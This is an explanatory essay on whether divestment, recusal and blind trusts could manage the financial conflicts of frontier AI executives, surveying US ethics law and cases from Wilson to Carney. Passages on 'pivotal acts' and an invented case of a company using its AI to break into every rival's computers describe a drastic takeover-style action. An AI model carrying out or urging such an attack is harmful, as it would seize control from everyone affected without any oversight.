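# Divestment, Recusal and Blind Trusts for People Who Direct World-Altering AI Decisions

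## What is the conflict, and in which decisions does it arise?

A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when a private interest could improperly influence a judgment they owe to others, whether or not it does. Examples include a judge who owns shares in a company that comes before the court and a minister whose sister bids for a government contract. The three main remedies in public ethics law are for the official to sell the holding, step aside from the decision, or put the assets in a trust that hides its contents from their owner.

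The executives and directors of AI companies are not public officials, and the rules for officials mostly do not apply to them. Yet some of their decisions may affect far more people than a minister's do. A few companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), build the most capable AI systems, known as "frontier" systems. Leaders of both companies say openly that the technology could escape human control. Many of the people in charge also hold shares whose value depends on how fast their company builds and sells it. Whether divestment, recusal or blind trusts could work for them depends first on where their financial interests conflict with their duties, which varies considerably from one decision to the next.

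### Duty and money

The standard analysis of conflicts of interest comes from *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It distinguishes a primary interest from a secondary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as the patient's health for a physician or sound findings for a researcher. The secondary interest is something else the person wants, such as income, and there is usually nothing wrong with wanting it. A conflict arises when circumstances tend to give the secondary interest too much weight in a judgment that should rest on the primary one. Thompson did not think money was worse than ambition or loyalty to friends, but rules concentrate on money because outsiders can count it.

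Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is not an accusation of bias. A surgeon who part-owns a clinic has a conflict even if they send patients there only for medical reasons. Nobody can inspect the surgeon's motives, and the surgeon may misread them too. The rules are therefore based on ownership, which anyone can check.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson graded by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the judgment and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the sum at stake and the person's discretion. The harm is greater when more people are affected and when nobody can hold the decision-maker accountable. A founder with billions of dollars in shares, wide discretion and no outside reviewer has a severe conflict by every one of these measures.

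A company director's ordinary duty is largely to the company and its shareholders, so a profitable choice often fulfils that duty. But when a decision would change the world for everyone, the director also owes sound judgment, morally if not always legally, to people who own no shares. In Thompson's terms, the shareholders' profit then changes from a primary interest to a secondary one.

### Decisive action

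The extreme case is decisive action, in which one actor tries to change the course of AI development for everyone, such as by stopping all rival projects. The idea predates any system that could carry it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that uses an early powerful AI to make the world lastingly safer from later ones. His usual example is an AI that melts the specialised chips every other AI would need to run, which he uses to illustrate how drastic the act would have to be.

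The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticizes the idea of a pivotal act and prefers a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions together bring about the safer state. He argues that a company planning a pivotal act gives everyone else good reason to fear it, which worsens the race the company hopes to end.

"Decisive action" is a broader term than "pivotal act". A pivotal act turns out well by definition, whereas a decisive action may fail, or succeed and do great harm, and the people who choose it cannot know beforehand which it will be. For conflicts of interest, the important difference between Yudkowsky's act and Critch's process is that the process involves more people, who stand to gain different things from it, while the act depends on the judgment of whoever controls the system.

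### Who gains and who loses

Most decisions at an AI company fall well short of that. Five of them, from the routine to the extreme, move money in quite different directions:

| Decision | Who gains money | Who loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release a risky model | The company and its shareholders, through sales | Rivals, who lose customers; anyone the model harms |
| Withhold it | Rivals with a similar model on sale | The company, in lost sales, though it can still use the model itself |
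| Pause one's own training | Rivals, who close the gap or pull ahead | The company and its shareholders |
| Seek limits on the whole industry | Often the company in the lead, which keeps its lead and saves on training | Smaller firms that are still catching up; sellers of chips |
| Use one's own AI to stop rivals | The company, as the only supplier left | Rivals and their shareholders; customers, who now face a single seller |

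Caution costs a company money when it decides whether to release a model or pause its own training. This is the familiar kind of conflict, and a company that holds back at its own expense gives outsiders some evidence that it is sincere about safety. Supporting limits on the whole industry is much weaker evidence, because the cautious choice may also be the profitable one. The same is true of stopping rivals by force, where far more money is at stake.

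An industry-wide limit can favour the leader. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B. If A alone stops for six weeks, its lead shrinks by about half. If both stop, A keeps its three-month lead and sells the better product for six extra weeks without paying for the next round of training. A newcomer with a worse product loses six weeks in which it might have caught up.

Critics made roughly this point in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported the worry that a slowdown would entrench the largest labs just as many others were trying to catch up. Competitors who agree to hold back also risk breaking antitrust law, so the companies want an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request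 a ruse.

Whether a limit favours the leading company depends on its terms. A speed limit or a freeze preserves the gap between A and B. A ceiling on capability closes the gap, at least for a while, because A has to wait at the ceiling and B reaches it three months later. If companies may pass the ceiling once they have proved their safeguards, the advantage probably shifts back to whichever company can afford the largest safety team.

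Two of the September critics disagree about how Amodei's moral concerns relate to his self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the accompanying newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf concluded that the two cannot be aligned. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argued nearly the opposite, that the wish for a slower pace may be sincere and that a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the frontier labs. If Karpf is right, one can watch for decisions that put financial interest ahead of moral concerns. Ben Thompson's possibility is harder to deal with, because when both motives favor the same decision, the company's conduct doesn't reveal which one determined it.

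### The decisions of November and December 2026

AI companies already face milder versions of these choices. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This fear is weak evidence of actual bias because it concerns a future choice, but it describes a conflict of interest exactly. The employees' own pay probably includes company shares.

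One option under debate is for companies to keep future frontier models for internal use. A company that did this would give up less than it seems to, since it can use an unsold model for its own research and perhaps widen its lead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

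Six days later Amodei gave an example of such a sacrifice. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the news came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay without an incident forcing it or an agreement binding rivals to match it, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a call for everyone to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges the wider record mixed, because Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against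 its near-term interests and sometimes doesn't.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can pull its competitors toward safer practices, and can do so more effectively when it is in the lead. That may well be true, but it creates a harder kind of conflict, because duty and profit then both favor Anthropic staying ahead. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An enormous sum of money now depends on whether it comes to believe this, and some well-informed people don't share Amodei's optimism. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants a pause as soon as possible.

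OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on the same day, 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), all labs would share the limits, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that cautious labs need shared rules so as not to fall behind, and says that its own pause in training this year came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify a starting level, an inspector or a penalty for labs that break the rules. Without those details, nobody can work out whom the limits would favour.

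The choice of measure has financial consequences too. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the week before. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and described perplexity's drawbacks. The score covers only pretraining, so it misses much of what a model learns during later reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Labs could game the score, and a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

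These objections look sound. But a cap on perplexity would most restrict a lab that is strongest in pretraining and would spare one that is strongest in reinforcement learning, so Pachocki and Kaplan each work for a company with a financial stake in the answer to a technical question. The conflict here is fairly mild, because other researchers can test what both of them say.

### Seven people and five days

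An invented case shows the conflict at full strength, with no time for outside researchers to test anything. Imagine an AI company worth $800 billion. Seven executives and directors will make the decision:

- The chief executive, a founder, owns 3% of the company, worth $24 billion.
- The chief scientist, also a founder, owns 1%, worth $8 billion.
- The chief operating officer holds $400 million in shares.
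- The finance chief holds $150 million in shares.
- An investor on the board owns no shares personally but is a partner in a venture fund that owns 5%.
- A retired diplomat on the board holds $2 million in shares, received as director's pay.
- A professor of computer science on the board has no shares, only an annual fee.

The company's engineers report that an unreleased system could break into the computers of every rival project in the world and stop them from training new models for years. The safety staff believe that one rival is five days from completing a system that nobody will be able to control. Their estimates of the chance that this system causes a worldwide catastrophe range from 2% to 40%. No government has asked the company to act, and the seven doubt that any government could act in time.

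Suppose that success would triple the company's value. The chief executive would gain $48 billion and the diplomat $4 million. If the seven hold back and the rival's system proves both safe and better, the shares might halve, and the chief executive would lose $12 billion. Acting also carries a financial risk, since an attack that failed or came to light could ruin the company in court. Still, a chief executive who was confident of success would see far more to gain from acting than from waiting.

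All seven also have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but they share it with the rest of humanity, so it creates no conflict. Their financial interest creates one when each of them has to settle on a figure between 2% and 40%. Someone who settles on 3% would probably refuse to attack every competitor in the world, while someone who settles on 30% might feel obliged to. The prospect of $48 billion could move an honest person from one figure to the other without their noticing. With five days and such uncertain evidence, neither the other six nor anyone outside could tell whether it had.

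## How do the three remedies work for public officials?

If the chief executive in that invented case held a federal office and owned the same shares, taking part in the decision would probably be a crime. A United States criminal statute generally forbids executive-branch officials to act on matters that affect their own money. The three remedies are ways to comply with it, and officials can also apply for a waiver, which is permission to take part despite the conflict. The federal Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes the regulations, and ethics officials in each department apply them.

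### The criminal statute

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title applies to executive branch officers and employees, including temporary advisers, and to the directors and staff of the Federal Reserve banks. They may not participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. An official can break this law without a corrupt motive and even when the decision is right. The same chapter, *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), sets the penalty at up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation.

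OGE's regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), define the statute's phrases and give examples of each. Personal participation means direct involvement, which includes actively supervising a subordinate who handles the matter. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it doesn't settle the outcome. Giving advice or approving a single critical step can be enough. But a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation for fraud may tell the investigators how many staff the agency can hire, because that question is peripheral to the case.

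A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class" of them. Contracts, lawsuits and a regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants qualify, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. In OGE's examples, planning the American response to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, but deciding whether to seize a specific oil tanker in the war zone is. By the same reasoning, an official who drafts training limits for a handful of frontier AI companies is handling a particular matter, while one who works on a bill about automation across the whole economy is not.

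The statute doesn't cover broad policy because nearly everyone has some stake in it, and disqualifying them all would leave nobody to make policy. Oddly, this means officials are freer to act on their own interests when a decision affects more people. An order to shut down every rival AI project would probably still count as a particular matter because it targets an identifiable group of companies, even though it would affect everyone else too.

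The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. This means a close causal link between the decision and the gain or loss, and a real possibility that the gain or loss will occur. Its size doesn't matter, but effects that occur only through the general economy don't count. An environmental inspector who will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from a large waste company may inspect that company, since the inspection is unlikely to affect the company's ability to pay the pension. An official who owns land beside a federal site in New Mexico must stay out of a decision to lease the site to a mining company, because the lease would make the official's land more valuable.

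Section 208 also treats some other people's financial interests as an official's own. It covers the interests of the official's spouse, minor children and general partners, of any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job or has arranged one. A federal scientist who sits unpaid on a university's board therefore has a conflict when the university applies to the scientist's agency for a grant, even though the scientist will receive none of the money. The clause about employers would disqualify nearly everyone at an AI company if it applied there.

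Section 208 does not bind the president or vice president, so a president who owned shares in an AI company could make decisions affecting that company without breaking the statute. The chapter's definitions exclude them from the terms "officer" and "employee", along with members of Congress and federal judges. Judges have a separate recusal statute.

### Small holdings and waivers

Some interests are too small or too remote to worry about, and Congress lets OGE exempt them by regulation. The main exemptions for investments in the Code of Federal Regulations are as follows:

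| Holding | Matter | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversified mutual fund | Any that affects the fund's holdings | None |
| Mutual fund concentrated in the affected industry | Any that affects the fund's holdings | $50,000 across all such funds |
| Publicly traded shares | A case or contract in which the company is a party | $15,000 |
| Publicly traded shares | A case or contract that affects the company although it is not a party | $25,000 |
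| Publicly traded shares | A general rule for a class of companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all those affected |

The limits on shares apply to the combined holdings of the official, spouse and minor children. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) raised the basic limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002), and it remains there. A rising share price can push an official over the limit halfway through a project, so OGE suggests a standing order with a broker to sell whenever the holding exceeds it. The exemptions for shares do not cover private companies, so an official with $500 of stock in a start-up has a disqualifying interest in that start-up's contract.

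Officials with larger interests can apply for a waiver. The official must disclose the interest in full to the person responsible for their appointment. Before the official acts, that person must find in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the official's work. The factors include how much discretion the official has, how sensitive the matter is and how large the holding is relative to the official's total wealth. For example, $100,000 in shares might be disqualifying for someone with savings of $300,000 but negligible for a billionaire. The official's good character is not a valid reason to grant the waiver.

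Members of federal advisory committees face a looser test. They can take part if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, and the agency may consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without a financial interest. In many technical fields, the people who know the most also have a financial stake. The law therefore explicitly accepts some risk of bias in exchange for advisers' expertise. The test for officials who make the decisions is formally stricter, although the regulations also let the agency consider the need for their services.

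Agencies are supposed to consult OGE, when practicable, before granting either kind of waiver, and anyone may request a copy. But the person responsible for the appointment decides whether to grant one, and may have their own reasons for wanting the official in the job.

### Recusal and the appearance rule

Officials recuse themselves by not participating. Participation includes advice, recommendations and supervision, so a recused official can't give an opinion when asked at a meeting, or leave the decision to a deputy and then tell the deputy what to do. In one of OGE's examples, an Education Department employee stands in for her supervisor at a meeting and realises that the discussion will cover a bulletin for which her spouse is producing the charts. She leaves the meeting and then tells her supervisor why.

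A recused official can know about a matter without participating in it, but someone who knows how a decision is going will find it hard not to comment. Senior officials therefore often use a screen, which keeps both the matter and information about it away from them. The official lists the companies and subjects that create a conflict. A gatekeeper, often a chief of staff or a lawyer, checks incoming papers and meeting requests against the list and sends any that match to someone else. The substitute decides without consulting the recused official. Colleagues also need to know about the arrangement, or one of them will eventually mention the matter to the official.

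In an ordinary office, the supervisor handles much of the recusal process. Employees who are likely to receive assignments that pose a conflict of interest should warn the supervisor, who can give them to someone else. Officials who choose their own assignments have to keep themselves out of such matters. The regulations require a written recusal statement only in certain cases, such as when an ethics agreement with OGE calls for evidence of compliance. Outsiders therefore have no document to check for many recusals.

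Section 208 does not treat the interests of parents, adult children, friends or former employers as the official's own. A second rule covers many of these relationships. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), officials should stay out of a matter when a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question their impartiality, unless an ethics official clears them to take part.

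This appearance rule, section 2635.502, applies when a matter is likely to affect the finances of someone in the official's household. It also applies when a party to the matter, or a party's representative, has a "covered relationship" with the official. The covered relationships include:

- a person or company with which the official has or seeks a business relationship beyond ordinary shopping;
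- a member of the household or a close relative;
- an employer of the official's spouse, parent or child;
- an organisation for which the official worked within the past year;
- an organisation in which the official is an active participant, such as a charity whose fundraising drive they run.

Officials can apply the same test to relationships outside the list. For example, a Defense Department employee might be testing a jet engine made by a company division that the employee's lifelong best friend runs. The employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would have doubts. Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations notes that a supervisor may also withhold work because of appearance concerns that fall outside the rule.

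The appearance rule is narrower than the criminal statute in one respect, because its specific triggers apply only to matters with identifiable parties, such as a contract or an investigation. For example, a Labor Department employee may help draft a safety law for all but the smallest employers, even if it would raise costs at the large corporation where their spouse works as an administrative assistant.

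The agency can authorise participation when the government's interest in having that official outweighs the likely doubts. It considers how much discretion the official would have, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. A tax auditor who has almost finished a long, complex audit might be allowed to complete it even though the auditor's child has just taken a junior management job at the company. An investigator who recently left a brokerage house probably could not investigate insider trading there, even after cutting all financial ties. The official's reputation for honesty is again irrelevant. An authorisation under this rule cannot resolve a conflict under section 208, which needs its own waiver or exemption.

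The regulation gives employees no reason to stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. An official who owned no shares but strongly believed that AI would save or destroy the world would not have a conflict under either rule because of that belief.

### Divestment and the tax bill

Selling the asset ends the conflict it created, and the official can then take part in the decision. An official may sell voluntarily, or an agency can order a sale if the holding seriously conflicts with the official's duties or the agency's mission. Some agencies ban certain investments. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, forbids certain employees to own stock in commercial banks, and an employee who breaks that rule can't rely on the $15,000 exemption.

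Senior appointees usually apply these remedies through an ethics agreement. A nominee for a post that requires Senate confirmation discloses their finances, and ethics officials identify the likely conflicts. The nominee then agrees in writing which assets to sell, which outside positions to resign and which matters to avoid. The usual deadline for these steps is three months after confirmation, with extensions for unusual hardship. Until the official sells an asset, they have to stay out of matters that affect it.

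A sale can also trigger a large tax bill, which might put wealthy people off public service. To address this, Congress created the certificate of divestiture in 1989, which lets officials defer the capital gains tax if they obtain it before selling. The Office of Government Ethics set up the procedure in *Public Financial Disclosure, Conflicts of Interest, and Certificates of Divestiture* (1990). Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the aim is to ease the burden of a required sale so that the government can attract and keep highly qualified people.

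Section 1043 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, lets the seller defer tax on the gain by reinvesting the proceeds within 60 days in US government bonds or diversified funds that meet OGE's rules. The seller owes tax immediately only on gain that corresponds to proceeds not reinvested this way.

Suppose the founder of an AI company joins the cabinet with shares worth $500 million that originally cost $10 million. An ordinary sale would produce a gain of $490 million. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, so the founder would owe about $117 million, before any state tax. With a certificate, the founder can move the full $500 million into a diversified fund and owe nothing for now. If the founder puts only $400 million into the fund and spends the other $100 million on a house, $100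 million of the gain is taxed immediately, for a bill of $23.8 million.

The certificate postpones the tax but does not cancel it. The fund takes on the old shares' cost of $10 million for tax purposes, so if the founder leaves office after four years and sells the fund for $600 million, the taxable gain is $590 million. The delay is in effect an interest-free four-year loan of $117 million from the Treasury, worth about $25 million if money earns 5% a year. A founder who keeps the fund until death may do better, because current law generally lets heirs treat its value at the founder's death as its cost, which eliminates the capital gains tax on the earlier gain.

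Executive-branch officers and employees and judicial officers are eligible for a certificate of divestiture, as are their spouses and minor or dependent children if the conflict rules attribute those relatives' property to the official. The same section of the U.S. Code excludes special government employees, the temporary staff and advisers who serve no more than 130 days a year. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) must also find that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with a conflict rule. OGE's *Certificate of Divestiture* (2026) contains one such finding. It also excludes ordinary compensation income, so it probably gives no relief on any part of a stock award that the tax code treats as pay. An executive who stayed at a private company and sold the same shares for equally good reasons would not qualify.

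### Qualified blind and diversified trusts

The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 created two kinds of trust for officials, the qualified blind trust and the qualified diversified trust. A private arrangement labeled a blind trust has no special standing under these rules. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Qualified Trusts* page, only OGE can certify a qualified trust, and the official must consult it before starting to create one.

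Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the trustee of a blind trust must normally be a bank or an investment adviser, and no single person may own or control more than 10% of it. The trustee can't have been a business partner or affiliate of the official, and none of its directors, officers or employees may be a relative of the official. The official may interview candidates and describe general aims, such as steady income or long-term growth, but may not ask for shares in a particular industry. OGE approves the trustee and supplies the model trust document.

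Once the trust is running, the official and the trustee may not discuss it aloud, and OGE reads each proposed written message before it is sent. The official may write only to ask for cash, restate general financial needs, report that a new law forbids a certain asset, or tell the trustee to sell all of an asset originally placed in the trust that conflicts with later duties. The official may not tell the trustee to keep an asset. Every quarter, the trustee reports the trust's total value without naming the investments. The trustee also files the trust's tax return, which the official may not see.

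An official who puts $500 million of shares in one AI company into a blind trust still knows that the trust holds them and still stands to gain if the company does well. Section 208 therefore continues to apply to each original asset until the trustee notifies the official that the trust has completely disposed of it or that the holding is worth less than $1,000. If the trustee sold 99% of those shares, $5 million worth would remain in the trust, and the official would still have to stay out of the company's affairs.

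A blind trust is a slow way to divest the original asset. The trustee decides when to sell it, so the official may have to remain recused for months or years. Only what the trustee buys afterwards is hidden from the official. The conflict laws do not apply to those new investments, since an official can't favour a holding they don't know about.

A qualified diversified trust restricts what can go in, so the conflict laws stop applying to the original assets as soon as they enter the trust. The initial portfolio must consist of readily marketable securities, with no more than 5% of its value in any one company and no more than 20% in any one economic or geographic sector. It also can't include companies with substantial activities in the official's main area of responsibility. With these limits, no single holding should matter much. Secrecy is also tighter, because the trustee prepares and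 files the official's personal tax return. But someone whose fortune is in one company can't use this kind of trust without first selling nearly all of that stake.

Both kinds of trust are rare. The Office of Government Ethics estimated in *Executive Branch Qualified Trust Documents* (2025) that an average of two people a year would use its trust paperwork. For most officials, it is probably easier to sell the shares that create a conflict and buy a diversified mutual fund, which is exempt from section 208 at any value and requires no trustee.

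### What the system assumes

The rules are written for officials who work for the state. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts an official's federal salary and benefits from section 208, except in decisions that specially affect that person's own pay. A Justice Department lawyer may review a bill that would raise pay for federal employees generally, including the lawyer. An employee of a government supply office may help evaluate whether to privatise the entire office, even though that would eliminate the employee's job.

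But if the government adopts a plan to turn that office into a private company owned by its employees, the same person needs a waiver to help carry it out. Their financial interest would then come partly from a job at the new company, not only from a federal salary. The exemption makes sense because public employees own no shares in the government and their pay rarely depends on which way a decision goes. Once they have sold their outside investments, their job gives them little financial reason to prefer one policy to another.

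Recusal also depends on a substitute who has no conflict. A large government can usually find one easily. If a cabinet secretary owns shares in a company, the deputy probably doesn't, and the deputy's salary doesn't depend on the secretary's investments. When someone is hard to replace, the rules start to allow exceptions, as they do for the tax auditor near the end of a complex audit and the adviser with rare expertise.

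Recusal is hardest to arrange for a president. When a cabinet secretary steps aside, a deputy can take over the decision or the president can reassign it, but a president has no superior who can do the same. The Constitution lets the vice president take over from a president who is unable to serve, but it provides no routine way to hand over a single decision because of a shareholding. Section 208 does not stop presidents from keeping their investments and deciding matters that affect those investments.

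## How well have the remedies worked in government?

Six well-documented cases in the United States and Canada from 1953 to 2026 tested the remedies. They can show how a remedy fails but not how often, because an official who sells some shares and then does the job without incident rarely makes the news.

### Selling the shares

In January 1953 President Eisenhower nominated Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors (GM), as secretary of defense. GM was the nation's largest defence contractor, and Wilson owned 40,000 of its shares, according to American Heritage's *How one of our most enlightened business leaders became the symbol*. The U.S. Department of Defense puts their value at more than $2.5 million. Wilson hoped to keep the shares, but the Senate Armed Services Committee objected. He agreed to sell only reluctantly and after some delay, according to the Library of Congress (2016).

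Wilson gave his family as much as a fifth of the stock and sold the rest, which cost him several hundred thousand dollars in capital gains tax, according to Time's *The Testing of Engine Charlie*. The Senate then confirmed him by 77 votes to 6, Time reported. The certificate of divestiture, which would have let him defer the tax, was introduced 36 years later. Under today's criminal statute, any shares that went to his wife would still count as his own.

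Recusal would have been awkward for him because his deputy, Roger Kyes, was a GM vice president. Kyes told the senators they could bar him from decisions affecting the company, according to Stars and Stripes (1953), and he too ended up selling his stake.

Selling his shares did not remove Wilson's bias towards GM. When a senator asked whether he could make a decision that hurt the company, he said he could, but couldn't imagine having to, because he had always thought the country's interests and GM's were the same. The hearing was closed, and according to Conversable Economist (2012), reporters heard a cruder version, "What's good for General Motors is good for the country." It is hard to say whether his bias affected any contract. American Heritage notes that he cut $5 billion from the defence budget in his first year, so he was hardly generous to contractors in general, but a smaller budget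 could still have favoured GM.

Henry Paulson's case was a much harder test of the same remedy. Paulson ran the investment bank Goldman Sachs until President George W. Bush made him Treasury secretary in 2006. He sold all his Goldman stock, worth close to $500 million. He also promised to avoid substantive contact with Goldman's executives throughout his term unless he first obtained a waiver, according to the New York Times report *Paulson's Calls to Goldman Tested Ethics* (2009). This promise was stricter than what his predecessors had accepted, and it added a form of recusal to the divestment.

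In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the government rescued the insurer AIG a day later. AIG owed money to many banks, including Goldman, which received about $13 billion as a result of the bailout, according to City AM's *Paulson faces ethics spat over Goldman*. Paulson was one of the officials deciding which firms to save. He got his waiver between 2:30 and 3 p.m. on 17 September, the day after the government announced the rescue. His calendars, which Capitalmind (2009) quotes from the Times report, show 26 conversations with Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, before he got the waiver. Two calls took place earlier that day.

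The calendars don't record what the two men discussed, and a Treasury secretary has ordinary reasons to call the head of a large bank during a panic. Paulson's spokeswoman denied that he had helped Goldman more than its rivals. Goldman maintains that it had no material risk because it had fully hedged the gap between what AIG owed it and what AIG had paid. If that is right, the rescue was worth less to Goldman than the $13 billion suggests. But a hedge pays out only if the firm that sold it can pay, and several such firms were in trouble that week.

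Cliff Stearns, a Republican congressman who questioned Paulson about the calls, argued that Paulson still had a stake in Goldman's success after the sale because his reputation was bound up with the firm, where he had spent 32 years. On this view, the sale removed the financial interest, and the promise to avoid contact was supposed to deal with the loyalty that remained. The promise failed, but Paulson told Congress that it would have been wrong to recuse himself, in remarks quoted in Channel 4's *Paulson and Goldman Sachs*. He had a point, because a Treasury secretary who couldn't speak to one of the largest investment banks would have been of limited use that week.

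The waiver also came too late to serve its purpose, which is to have someone else weigh the conflict before the official acts. Robert Wechsler of City Ethics, a group that advises local governments, objected that an internal lawyer granted it by e-mail, possibly without knowing all the facts. Wechsler also noted that by then nobody could check what Paulson and Blankfein had discussed.

### Trusts over assets everyone knew about

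Presidents and prime ministers find recusal harder than a Treasury secretary does, so they often use a trust instead. Lyndon Johnson's family controlled a broadcasting company in Austin, Texas, that had grown from a radio station Lady Bird Johnson bought in 1943. Its stations needed licences from the Federal Communications Commission, and Johnson appointed members of the commission after he became president in November 1963.

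The family placed its controlling stake in a trust run by two of Johnson's friends. The later rules for qualified trusts would normally exclude such trustees. Robert Caro's biography *The Passage of Power* (2012) describes Johnson continuing to direct the business by telephone. But even a scrupulous bank as trustee would not have solved the main problem, because the trust kept the stations and both Johnson and his regulators knew who owned them. Each commission decision on Austin broadcasting therefore affected the president's finances, whether or not anyone did him a favour.

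Canada has tried a far more careful version of the same approach since 2025. Mark Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management, which oversees more than US$1 trillion, until January 2025 and became prime minister two months later. At the end of 2024 he held 409,300 Brookfield stock options worth about US$6.8 million, according to Parliament Audit's *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026). *Where Brookfield sits in every room* (Taylor, 2026) points out that he is also entitled to a share of the profits of a Brookfield fund he used to chair, and that this share vests in 2032. The fund's largest asset is its stake in Westinghouse, which makes nuclear reactors.

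Carney put his assets in a blind trust. Canadian law, unlike the American rules, counts this as divestment even before the trustee sells anything. The federal ethics commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, acknowledged to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that this approach has a weakness, because Carney knows what he put into the trust and could profit from decisions that raise its value. The trustee may have sold some of those assets since, but Carney isn't allowed to know. The committee's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026) collects the evidence on his arrangements.

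The commissioner therefore added a screen in July 2025. It covers 103 companies, most of them connected to Brookfield, which owns about 2,000. Civil servants flag any decision that might affect one of the 103 companies. Michael Sabia, the country's top civil servant, then decides whether the screen applies, and Carney's chief of staff must agree. If it applies, Carney hears nothing about the matter until the decision has taken effect.

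By the time Sabia testified in November 2025, officials had examined 13 cases and screened Carney from six. By June 2026 he had abstained from at least 17 deliberations, according to Osman (2026), in *Carney abstained from at least 17 government deliberations*. These included the national nuclear energy strategy, which bears directly on Westinghouse, and a $3.1 billion injection into the federal housing agency. The screen does keep him out of some important decisions, but it also means that the prime minister had no say in his own government's nuclear strategy, which is a serious drawback of keeping the options.

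The screen's largest gap is its exception for matters of "general application". Carney may take part in a decision that affects a broad class of people or companies, unless a listed company has a disproportionate interest in it. Sabia and the chief of staff treated the 2025 budget bill as general even though one of its measures gave tax credits to the nuclear industry. Duff Conacher of the campaign group Democracy Watch told the Commons committee that such matters make up 99% of a prime minister's decisions. That figure is a campaigner's estimate, but a prime minister does spend most of the day on broad policy, and an investor with holdings across the economy can gain a great deal from it.

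Witnesses also disagreed about who should run a screen. Both administrators of Carney's screen work for him, and Conacher argued that nobody the prime minister can dismiss at will is independent. Others replied that these two already see every paper that reaches Carney, so nobody else could run the screen as effectively. Unpublished's *An ethics report just called on Mark Carney to sell his investments* reported that Sabia resolved his own conflict by selling his Brookfield shares. He said he sold them to manage the screen better.

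In April 2026 the committee recommended that every prime minister have to sell such assets within 60 days of taking office, because a blind trust is not "true divestment". It also asked for a written log of screened matters and for administrators who are not political staff. The vote split along party lines, with the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois prevailing on the chair's casting vote and the four Liberals dissenting, according to a news report reproduced by NDP Transition Research. The Liberals complained that several recommendations seemed to target one man. The recommendations are therefore weak evidence that the arrangement failed, and von Finckenstein thinks the screen works well. His account of what Carney knows is better evidence of the trust's limits, because he has no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

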